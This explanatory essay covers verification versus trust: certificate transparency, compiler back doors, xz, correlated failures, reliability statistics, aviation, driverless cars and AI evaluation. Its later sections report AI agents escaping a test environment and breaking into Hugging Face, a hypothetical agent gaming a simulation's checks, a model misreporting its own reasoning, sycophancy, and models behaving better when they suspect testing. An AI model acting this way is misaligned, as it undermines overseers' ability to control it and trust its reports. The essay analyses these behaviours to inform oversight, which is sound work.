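When the traveller opens her bank's website on the airport wifi, whoever runs the network could send her to a copy of the site. So her browser asks the site for a certificate, a file that links the site's address to a public key. Only the site's owner should have the matching private key. The browser checks that the site has this private key, that the certificate is for the address she asked for, and that it is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that checks who controls an address. The authority's signature may depend on another certificate, so the browser follows the chain until it reaches a certificate on a list that came with the browser or the device.

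Laurie explains in *Certificate Transparency* that browsers accept several hundred authorities, any of which can vouch for any address. If there were 300, and each independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through a year without a serious failure, the chance that all of them would do so is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent. Even if the bank chooses a very careful authority, someone can still impersonate it by getting a certificate from a careless one.

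This happened to Google in 2011, through a Dutch certificate authority called DigiNotar. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports the investigation carried out for the Dutch government. An intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June, had reached the servers that issued certificates by 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, cancelled the false certificates it knew about and hired a security firm, but it kept the breach secret and missed a certificate for google.com. For weeks, someone used that certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran.

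DigiNotar admitted the breach only after an internet user in Iran posted on a forum about a warning they saw when trying to log in to Gmail, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011). Google's browser, Chrome, had a built-in list of the authorities Google used, which did not include DigiNotar, but customers of an ordinary bank had no such protection.

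DigiNotar's records could not show how much harm the intruder had done. The logs were on servers the intruder controlled, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found signs of tampering, so the absence of suspicious entries proved nothing. They identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. Browser makers then rejected every DigiNotar certificate, including the genuine ones on which Dutch government services relied. Laurie writes that for a time people in the Netherlands could not buy or sell cars or clear customs electronically. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

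### Logs that nobody can quietly change

Laurie and others at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. A log's operator can add certificates but cannot remove any without being noticed. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a draft to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is the operator's promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Chrome and Safari require at least two of these timestamps, according to the project's website, Certificate Transparency. Under this system, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to put the false google.com certificate in the logs, where Google could see it, use a certificate that browsers would reject, or corrupt the logs as well.

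Users do not have to trust a log operator's claims about what its log contains, because the logs use a structure called a Merkle tree. If they did, the logs would merely replace trust in authorities with trust in log operators. A Merkle tree depends on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. If the file changes, so does the string, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same string.

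Take a log of eight certificates. The operator calculates a hash for each, h1 to h8. It joins these in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives h12, h34, h56 and h78. Doing the same again gives h1234 and h5678, and hashing those two together gives a single hash called the root, which the operator signs and publishes. To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator supplies only three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. Whoever is checking then does four calculations:

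1. She hashes certificate 3 herself, which gives h3.
2. She combines h3 with h4, which gives h34.
3. She combines h12 with h34, which gives h1234.
4. She combines h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the published root.

If the two match, certificate 3 is in the log, because the operator has no practical way to invent hashes that would produce the same root from a certificate that was not in the log.

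Three hashes are enough because eight is 2³, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a billion certificates needs 30, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes each, those hashes make a 960-byte proof, which a phone can check in an instant. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* reports that many logs now hold over two billion certificates, so their proofs are one or two hashes longer.

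The same method shows that the operator has not changed or removed earlier entries. If the log held only certificates 1 to 4 yesterday, its root was h1234. The operator can now supply h5678, and anyone can confirm that the two hashes together give today's root, so the first four certificates are still there, unaltered. An operator could still show one tree to browsers and another to banks. Laurie proposes that everyone who uses the logs compare the roots they have received, since two conflicting roots signed by the same operator would prove that it had cheated. He admits that this comparison is harder to organise than the other checks.

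### Somebody has to look

A log gives the owner of an address a chance to notice a false certificate, but it does not stop anyone from issuing one, and owners sometimes fail to notice. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address belonging to the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare runs certificate logs and a service that warns customers about false certificates, yet it missed all twelve. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), written by an outsider, described them on a public mailing list on 3 September 2025. Others had already sent Cloudflare two private reports, but its staff had mishandled both.

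"We failed three times," Cloudflare wrote in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Its system sent no alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, it had too many certificates of its own for staff to review every alert, and because there were so many alerts, it had not turned them on for all of its addresses. Fina said it had made the certificates for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky, because most programs that look up addresses through 1.1.1.1 do not require a certificate to be in a log.

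The case resembles the dairy whose customers each assume that somebody else is sending samples to the laboratory. Laurie had warned that if logs grow too large for anyone to watch, they may as well not exist. The logs are growing because browser makers are shortening the life of certificates, to 47 days by 2029, so authorities will have to issue more of them. Feisty Duck adds that five organisations run the logs that hold most of the world's certificates. Unlike the mathematics, the checking needs upkeep, because these organisations have to replace old systems before they fail. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that one of them, Let's Encrypt, had scheduled its first-generation logs to close on 28 February 2026.

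### The tools that do the checking

A certificate shows the traveller that she has reached her bank, but not that the bank's software can be trusted. Someone could learn more about the software by reading its source code, the form in which programmers write it. But before a computer can run the software, a program called a compiler must translate the source code into an executable, a file of machine instructions that people can hardly read.

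*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how much that gap can hide. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, altered a compiler so that when it translated the login program, it added a secret password that would let him into any account. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have spotted this, so he also made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever it translated it. After compiling the altered source once, he could delete both changes from it. The clean source code would still produce a corrupt compiler, which would produce a corrupt login program.

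"You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," Thompson concluded. He pointed out that he could have put the trick in other tools that process programs, or in the code inside the hardware, where it would be even harder to detect. Reading source code doesn't show whether the tools that process it can be trusted, just as an auditor who checks every invoice will still get the wrong total from a rigged calculator.

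For many years nobody had a practical answer. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed one from a short suggestion that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. In the simplest case, the makers of the suspect compiler say that they used it to compile its own source code. The tester has that source code and a second compiler from somewhere else, and proceeds as follows:

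1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler.
2. Use the new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit for bit, with the suspect executable.

The new compiler will not look like the suspect one, because different compilers translate the same source differently. But if both are faithful translations of the same source, they should behave alike, so they should produce identical outputs when each compiles the same source code. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's trick and the second compiler does not, the outputs will differ. Wheeler proved this formally under stated assumptions and demonstrated the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and the large, widely used GCC.

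The second compiler can be slow, faulty or even malicious, provided that nothing in it affects this particular test. Wheeler points out that if the second compiler were used for everything, an attacker would have to corrupt only that one instead of both. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read the source code.

Reproducible builds apply a similar idea to ordinary programs. Developers remove accidental differences, such as the date and time of the build, so that anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical executable. If several unconnected groups compile it and publish the same hash, users no longer have to rely on the supplier's word that the file came from that source. This requires careful record-keeping, and Wheeler found that many organisations do not record enough to rebuild their own software.

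### A back door from a trusted colleague

In 2024 an attack on xz, a free file-compression program included in many Linux systems, avoided most of these checks. Someone using the name Jia Tan had sent the project useful improvements for more than two years and had become one of its two maintainers. Jia Tan then published a version containing a back door that would have let the attacker into servers around the world. Part of the back door was only in the package Jia Tan had prepared for release, not in the public source code. Rebuilding that package would not have exposed the back door, because a faithful rebuild would have contained it too.

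Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, was testing a database when he noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He investigated out of curiosity and found the back door. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions of the main ones.

People who want checking to replace trust can fairly say that xz was a failure of trust. The other developers had accepted Jia Tan's packages because of a good record, and routinely comparing the packages with the public source code would have revealed an unexplained difference. But nobody had made that comparison, and Freund was not running a security check. He could investigate his suspicion fully because the code was open, but he became suspicious only by luck. A more patient attacker could also have put all the malicious code in the public source, disguised as an ordinary mistake,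 where only a skilled and suspicious reader might have found it.

### When two checks make the same mistake

Adding more checks helps less when the checkers tend to miss the same faults. If each of two inspectors misses one fault in a hundred, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in ten thousand. But if the second inspector misses half of the faults that the first one misses, perhaps because they trained together, both will miss one in two hundred. That is 50 times as many, although each inspector still misses only one in a hundred.

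Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and choosing the output by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, tested the assumption that such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the task. Each program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Knight and Leveson ran the programs through a million random tests and compared the results with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

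Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But on some tests eight of them failed together. Even if every program had failed once in a hundred tests, a higher rate than any of them had, independent failures would produce such a coincidence only about once in five billion tests. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, a conclusion that Ganssle quotes. The programs probably failed together because some parts of the problem were hard for everybody. The students gave strikingly similar answers when asked which parts they had found most difficult.

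Supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment used only one problem, and the programmers were students, but it still refutes the idea that having separate authors guarantees separate mistakes. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment could establish independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. Wheeler argues that the finding leaves his own method intact because he is looking for a deliberate back door, and two unconnected compilers are very unlikely to contain the same one by accident. He accepts that both might make the same innocent error.

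The question has come up again because AI models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes. Companies also use one language model to check another's work. But different models learn from much of the same text, and their mistakes overlap. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of many language models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options, models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found the same trend that year, and also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

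The overlap may therefore grow as models improve, and buying the second model from another company only partly solves the problem. A different kind of check works better. The spending limit on the traveller's AI agent can be a few lines of ordinary code, which will not repeat the agent's misunderstanding of an e-mail because it doesn't process e-mails. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) similarly proposes that, for agents that run scientific computers, the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. Designers can also have an agent stop and ask when its checks disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a similar arrangement in a Swedish railway system, where two programs controlled the signals and any disagreement between them turned the lights red. This does not help when both checks make the same mistake.

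### What can be verified about an AI model

Some claims about an AI model are as easy to verify as claims about any other file. If the developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, anyone with a copy can check that it matches the original.

Finding out which model produced an answer is harder, because most models run on a company's own servers. One way is to compare outputs. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial offerings of Meta's Llama models against the versions Meta had published, and found a measurably different pattern of answers in 11 of them. Compressing a model to save money could cause such a difference. Another way is to have the server's chips sign a statement of what software they are running. Apple announced in 2024 that its devices would send certain AI requests only to servers that could prove they were running software listed in a public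 append-only log, which extends the idea behind Certificate Transparency to AI. Such statements are reliable only if the keys inside the chips stay secret. In 2025 researchers extracted such keys from Intel hardware by physically tampering with a server, using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

A proof of computation would remove the dependence on chips. The provider supplies a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input, and the customer can check it without seeing the model's parameters. Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. The zkLLM system, described in 2024, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, a modest size. Researchers have since worked on reducing the computation required, but even a proof that required no extra computation would show only that the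 intended model had run, not that its answer was correct.

Records of what an agent did can also go into an append-only log, so that neither the agent nor its owner can delete them unnoticed. The DigiNotar case shows why the log should be kept where the agent cannot reach it, and the Cloudflare case shows that someone has to read it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. OpenAI said that an existing monitoring program would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but the program was not running on those tests.

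None of this shows how a model will behave in a new situation. DeBardeleben imagines an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the job finish by loosening a tolerance or dropping the diagnostic that revealed the problem. The file would have the right hash, the right model would have run and the log would be complete, but the result would be worthless. The scientists might discover this from the log if they knew which change mattered.

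Wheeler's method does not help here either. A compiler's source code specifies what the compiler should do, so a tester can check whether the executable matches it. The closest thing an AI model has to source code is its training data and the program that trained it. Even if someone repeated the training at great expense and got exactly the same model, they could not predict from the training data what it will do when an airline cancels a flight in circumstances nobody has described.

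Interpretability researchers are trying to get round this by working out what the numbers inside a model do. In 2025 Anthropic published a study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. Researchers could check this explanation against the model's workings, and it was false. An AI agent's fluent apology needs the same kind of check. But the researchers said that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also relied on a simplified copy of the model, so somebody has to establish that the copy is faithful, which raises Thompson's problem again. Better tools could show why a model behaved as it did in many more cases, but researchers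 would still have to infer from those cases how it would behave in ones that nobody has examined.

### Where the checking stops

The traveller's browser calculates hashes for her, so she relies on the people who wrote the browser, the compiler that translated it and the company that made her phone. Thompson's objection applies to every check, because each one uses a tool that somebody made, and nobody can check every tool with another tool. Verification therefore fails if it is meant to replace trust altogether.

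The usual reply is that good design can make the part people must still trust small and public. Guix, a free software project, announced in 2023 that it could build its collection of over 22,000 software packages starting from a program of 357 bytes, about the length of three sentences. An expert can read all of it, and it requires far less trust than a compiler with millions of lines. But it only helps ensure that source code is translated faithfully, so it would not have exposed a back door that Jia Tan had written into the source code.

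Before Certificate Transparency, the traveller was safe only if every one of several hundred authorities was careful and honest. With public logs, it may be enough for one person to notice a false certificate and report it. If ten people are watching and each has a 50 per cent chance of noticing, the probability that at least one notices is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9 per cent. This again assumes that their failures are independent. Ten people who all depend on the same faulty alert system are no more likely to notice than one person who depends on it.

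With AI, engineers can reduce how much people must take on trust about the files, the logs and the limits on what an agent may do. They cannot yet do the same for the agent's judgement, which is what the traveller wants when her flight is cancelled. But verified limits reduce how much she has to assume about that judgement. If a good rebooking is worth 100 to her and a bad one could cost her 5,000, Coleman's condition requires the agent to succeed more than 98 per cent of the time. If a simple piece of checked code stops it from losing more than 300, the threshold falls to 75 per cent.

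## Can tests and experience show that a system is reliable enough?

Suppose the traveller's AI agent has made twenty bookings without a mistake. She needs it to succeed more than 98 per cent of the time, or more than 75 per cent if checked code limits her losses. Twenty correct bookings don't show that it meets the 98 per cent requirement, because an agent that gets only 95 per cent of bookings right would still have a 36 per cent chance of getting twenty right in a row.

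### What a clean record rules out

Statisticians deal with such records by asking which failure rates they make implausible. If the agent fails with probability p each time, and one booking does not affect the next, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any failure rate that would give the record less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest rate they cannot reject, which they call the 95 per cent upper bound, is therefore the p for which

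(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This approximation is called the rule of three, and it means the traveller would need about 150 bookings without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 2 per cent. It is rough for a rate as high as 25 per cent, but the exact equation gives 11 bookings, so her twenty are enough to justify using the agent with the cap.

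*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed surgeons who were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. It reminded them that such a record does not show the risk is zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct may still cut the duct in one of every 33 patients.

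Aviation regulators want a critical system on an airliner to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flying hours. By the rule of three, a test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets this standard. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years, and a thousand aircraft would need about 342 years. If the system failed once during the test, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

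The target is more reasonable than it looks. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a system that just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many such systems.

### Why fixing bugs does not solve the problem

In the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A single copy of a system that just met this target would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

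Engineers also fix bugs as they test software, so perhaps they could measure how fast a program improves and predict when it will be reliable enough. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its programmers had removed one bug, and on fewer than one in a thousand after they had removed six. If it kept improving at that pace, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

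Progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up early. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control system for which nearly twelve times as much testing raised the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and checking for one by testing means running the program for a long time again.

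The rule of three ignores whatever the tester believed beforehand, so Littlewood and Strigini also did the calculation in the Bayesian way, which starts from prior beliefs and updates them. For someone who starts with no idea how reliable a program is, they found that

probability of running another t hours without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 clean hours the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. To have even odds of a billion more hours, she would need to have seen a billion already. A tester with strong prior beliefs needs less testing, but then most of her confidence comes from the beliefs, and somebody has to justify those.

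Both pairs of researchers argued that even if software were this reliable, nobody could know it until the software had been in use for a very long time. Butler and Finelli concluded that society must either relax its reliability requirements or give up on proving by experiment that systems meet them, and they liked neither option. Having separate teams write several versions does not solve the problem, because the versions may share errors.

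Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more hours of operation, but the main doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that checked the system's outputs were correct. They complained that others had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, beyond which nobody could prove a system's reliability. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can practically collect. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than the one for its predecessor at Sizewell B.

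Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respected objected to putting probabilities on design faults at all, and thought that demanding such figures tempted people to deceive themselves. That danger is real, since a company that has to produce a figure of one in a billion will probably find a way to do so. But Littlewood and Strigini have a good reply, which is that anyone who says one way of building software is safer than another is already making a claim about how often accidents will happen, even if they don't give a number.

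### How airliners became safe anyway

Regulators approve airliners without waiting 342 years. *Design for Validation* reports that the British authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on computers to fly, although its head of avionics admitted that the authority could not fully verify some things about the software. Yet airliners are about as safe as their certificates imply. The traveller, who needed the chance of a fatal crash to be below one in a million, would want to see about three million flights without a fatal crash, and the world's airlines now make that many flights in about a month.

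Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, tries to explain how experts can be right about an aircraft's reliability when their tests cannot establish it. The official method is to test parts and then calculate the reliability of the whole aircraft from the results. Downer thinks this method cannot work as described, because no test reproduces the world exactly. For instance, testers check whether an engine can survive hitting birds by firing dead ones into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but engineers still argue about what kind of bird to use, how many to fire and at what speed.

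On his account, regulators rely mainly on how earlier aircraft have performed. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so most of a new airliner's design has already flown for millions of hours in earlier models. They put computerised flight controls and composite materials in passenger aircraft only after air forces had used them for decades. When an airliner crashes, investigators may spend years finding out why, and designers change the next aircraft accordingly. Pressure tests on the de Havilland Comet failed to reveal that stress built up at the corners of its square windows. Engineers learned this after two Comets broke up in the 1950s, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

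Concorde suggests what happens without this accumulated experience. It flew at twice the speed of other airliners and needed new wings, landing gear and alloys. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years. None crashed until July 2000, but even 50,000 safe flights would have shown only that Concorde crashed less than about once in 17,000 flights. Downer calculates that the one crash, outside Paris, made Concorde roughly ten times less reliable than conventional airliners, although a rate based on a single crash is very uncertain.

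Downer's argument has a weakness, because what counts as a "small change" is flexible. He cites research in which many aviation engineers described the move to composites as radical. If those aircraft had crashed, he could have called the change too large. Still, he makes a testable prediction that an industry without long experience operating stable designs will not match aviation's safety by copying its paperwork. His book *Rational Accidents* draws the wider conclusion that people should doubt the safety of other technologies for which experts claim the same reliability. He is thinking particularly of nuclear reactors, since there are few of them and their designs vary.

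### When the 737 changed

The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967, and its later versions had one of the longest service records of any airliner. For the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, Boeing fitted larger engines further forward and higher on the wing. These tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

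Boeing had commercial reasons to present the MAX as a modest update. Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to fly it without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest a million dollars per aircraft if such training proved necessary. IEEE Spectrum's *How the Boeing 737 Max Disaster Looks to a Software Developer* blames design shortcuts intended to make a new plane seem familiar. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, approved the MAX as an amendment to the 737's original certificate and left much of the detailed safety assessment, including that of MCAS, to Boeing employees. Stubblefield (2026), in *Boeing 737 Max*, attributes this kind of delegation partly to regulators' limited resources and to industries that innovate faster than regulators can follow.

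*The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020) describes how two new aircraft crashed within five months. On 29 October 2018, one crashed twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. In both crashes, a false sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull it up.

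Fifty years of safe 737 flights were good evidence about the parts that had not changed, but they included no experience of MCAS. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction within seconds and respond correctly. During development it had given MCAS more power to move the tail, without fully reconsidering what would happen if the software acted on a bad sensor reading. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives blamed the two 737 MAX crashes on faulty engineering assumptions, secrecy by Boeing's managers and very poor oversight by the FAA.

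Aviation's practice of learning from failure also broke down. The day before the Jakarta crash, a different crew had the same problem on the same aircraft and recovered with the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, but the aircraft went back into service. After the crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened before the software was ready.

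The MAX is only partly a case of a record that stopped applying. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, attributes the crashes to avoidable design shortcomings rather than the sort of surprise that even excellent tests would miss. An engineer could see the danger of relying on one sensor without three billion hours of testing. But the familiar name and the amended certificate made it easier not to look closely. Downer notes that regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for light modifications, but cannot define exactly what a light modification is. Classifying a design therefore takes judgment, and the manufacturer has an interest in the result.

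Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and it remained grounded for 21 months, according to Sterman and Quinn's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2023). Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited what the system could do. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the FAA has overhauled the way it certifies Boeing's aircraft since the crashes. On 3 August 2026 the FAA approved a smaller version, the MAX 7, again by amending an existing certificate. This time, according to the FAA (2026), its own staff performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls and other new or safety-critical features. The changes the FAA required included updates to the flight control software and the crew's warning system and a redesign of the engines' anti-icing system,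 according to Centre for Aviation's *Boeing receives FAA certification for 737 MAX 7* (2026).

Blue Sky News' *Boeing's Smallest 737 MAX Model Cleared to Fly* reports that Boeing had completed nearly 3,100 hours of flight and ground tests. Even if nothing had gone wrong, by the rule of three those tests would show only that serious failures happen less than about once in 1,000 hours. The target is a million times stricter, so the remaining confidence has to come from analysis and from experience with other 737s.

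### Driverless cars

Human drivers kill people much more often than airliners do, so a driverless car has an easier standard to meet than an airliner. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. They calculated that a fleet of 100 cars, driving round the clock at 25 miles an hour, would need twelve and a half years. A large commercial fleet can now cover that distance, though the proof seemed out of reach in 2016.

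Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the best-documented record. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the taxis' crash rates with human crash rates from the same areas, adjusted for where the taxis drove. The taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing a suspected serious injury or death. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this reduction was wide, from 39 to 99 per cent, because serious crashes are rare even among human drivers. The taxis also had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions.

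Waymo later reported about 90 per cent fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark over 127 million miles, up to September 2025. This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people on the roads where they operate, but much weaker evidence about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause an average of about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, and a fleet only as safe as they are would have a 25 per cent chance of causing none.

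The comparison has other limits. Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, although the company publishes data that outsiders can reanalyse. Many minor crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so someone choosing between a robot taxi and a sober professional driver might want a different comparison. A good record on dry city streets is also little evidence that the cars are safe in snow.

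Low crash rates can also hide a particular fault. In late 2025 the Austin school district reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses at least 19 times, some of them after the company had updated the software to prevent it. No child was hurt, so these incidents would not have counted as injury crashes. A car that drives better than people nearly everywhere may still be worse than human drivers at handling school buses, and parents would be right to care about that separately.

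The record is also only as reliable as the reporting behind it. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended the company's permits and accused it of withholding information about the crash. *Social vs. Interpersonal Trust and AV Safety* (2023) cites Cruise in arguing that the rules meant to give the public confidence in such companies are too weak. Aviation's record is easier to believe partly because companies cannot hide airliner crashes.

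### Models that change every few months

A general AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot or the traveller's booking agent, is in one way easier to test than a car, because it accumulates uses much faster. In July 2025 OpenAI said that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At that rate a model reaches three billion uses in little more than a day. Even a model that its developer replaces after six months has been used more times than most machines ever will be.

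A run of uses without reported failures is weaker evidence of reliability when nobody checks the system's answers. People notice when an aircraft crashes or a car hits a wall. But if a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose or invents a precedent for a lawyer, the user may never find out, or may find out and tell nobody. Nobody knows whether people notice one such failure in ten or one in a thousand. If they notice one in ten, a run of n uses without a reported failure supports an upper bound on the failure rate of 30 ÷ n instead of 3 ÷ n.

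The uses of a general AI model also differ too much to count together as one record of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that engineers had no way to convert reliability in one setting into reliability in another. Baron asks for a varied record, which a thousand correct flight bookings do not provide. Those bookings are weak evidence that the same agent will handle a refund dispute properly, and even weaker evidence that it can manage a pension. Unlike the makers of a braking system, the makers of a general model cannot list the conditions it will meet.

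Attackers make reliability harder to show, because the rule of three assumes that future cases are like random draws from the same population as past ones, and attackers choose their cases. If an AI model reveals a customer's password in response to one message in a billion, it will almost never do so by accident, but someone trying to steal passwords will search for that message and can reuse it once she finds it.

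Updates can also introduce faults that tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time, and the new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. Results from the company's standard tests and from a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew it within days. Unlike Boeing, an AI developer often cannot list what a change to a model has altered.

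A long series of good models from one company does not help as much as one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini considered a method of building software that has succeeded n times out of n, and an observer who knows nothing else about it. Her probability that it will succeed next time should be

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After ten successes, this probability is 11 ÷ 12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance that the next product fails to meet the standard. Even this estimate assumes that the company builds the next model in the same way as the last, which AI developers seldom do.

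### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests because engineers had deliberately programmed the software to detect laboratory conditions and lower emissions there. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model may come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because tests look different from real work and the model has learned to detect the difference.

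In May 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for a group of people. Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, so researchers also need to know whether its behaviour changes.

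In a joint study in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, placed models in situations where they could secretly break a rule or withhold information. After the researchers trained two models to avoid such covert actions, the rate fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers varied how strongly the reasoning expressed this suspicion, they found that the stronger the suspicion, the fewer covert actions the models took. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at spotting tests.

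That month Anthropic reported that in about 13 per cent of conversations in one set of automated tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected it was being tested. Such figures may be too low, because they count only the suspicions that a model puts into words. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns inside the model that seemed to represent the idea of a test, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common.

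Suppose a model gets through 1,000 tests without misbehaving, which seems to put its rate of misbehaviour below 0.3 per cent. If it recognised 900 of them as tests and would have behaved well in those however it behaves elsewhere, only the other 100 were informative, and the bound rises to 3 per cent. The testers cannot discard the 900, because they do not know which tests the model recognised.

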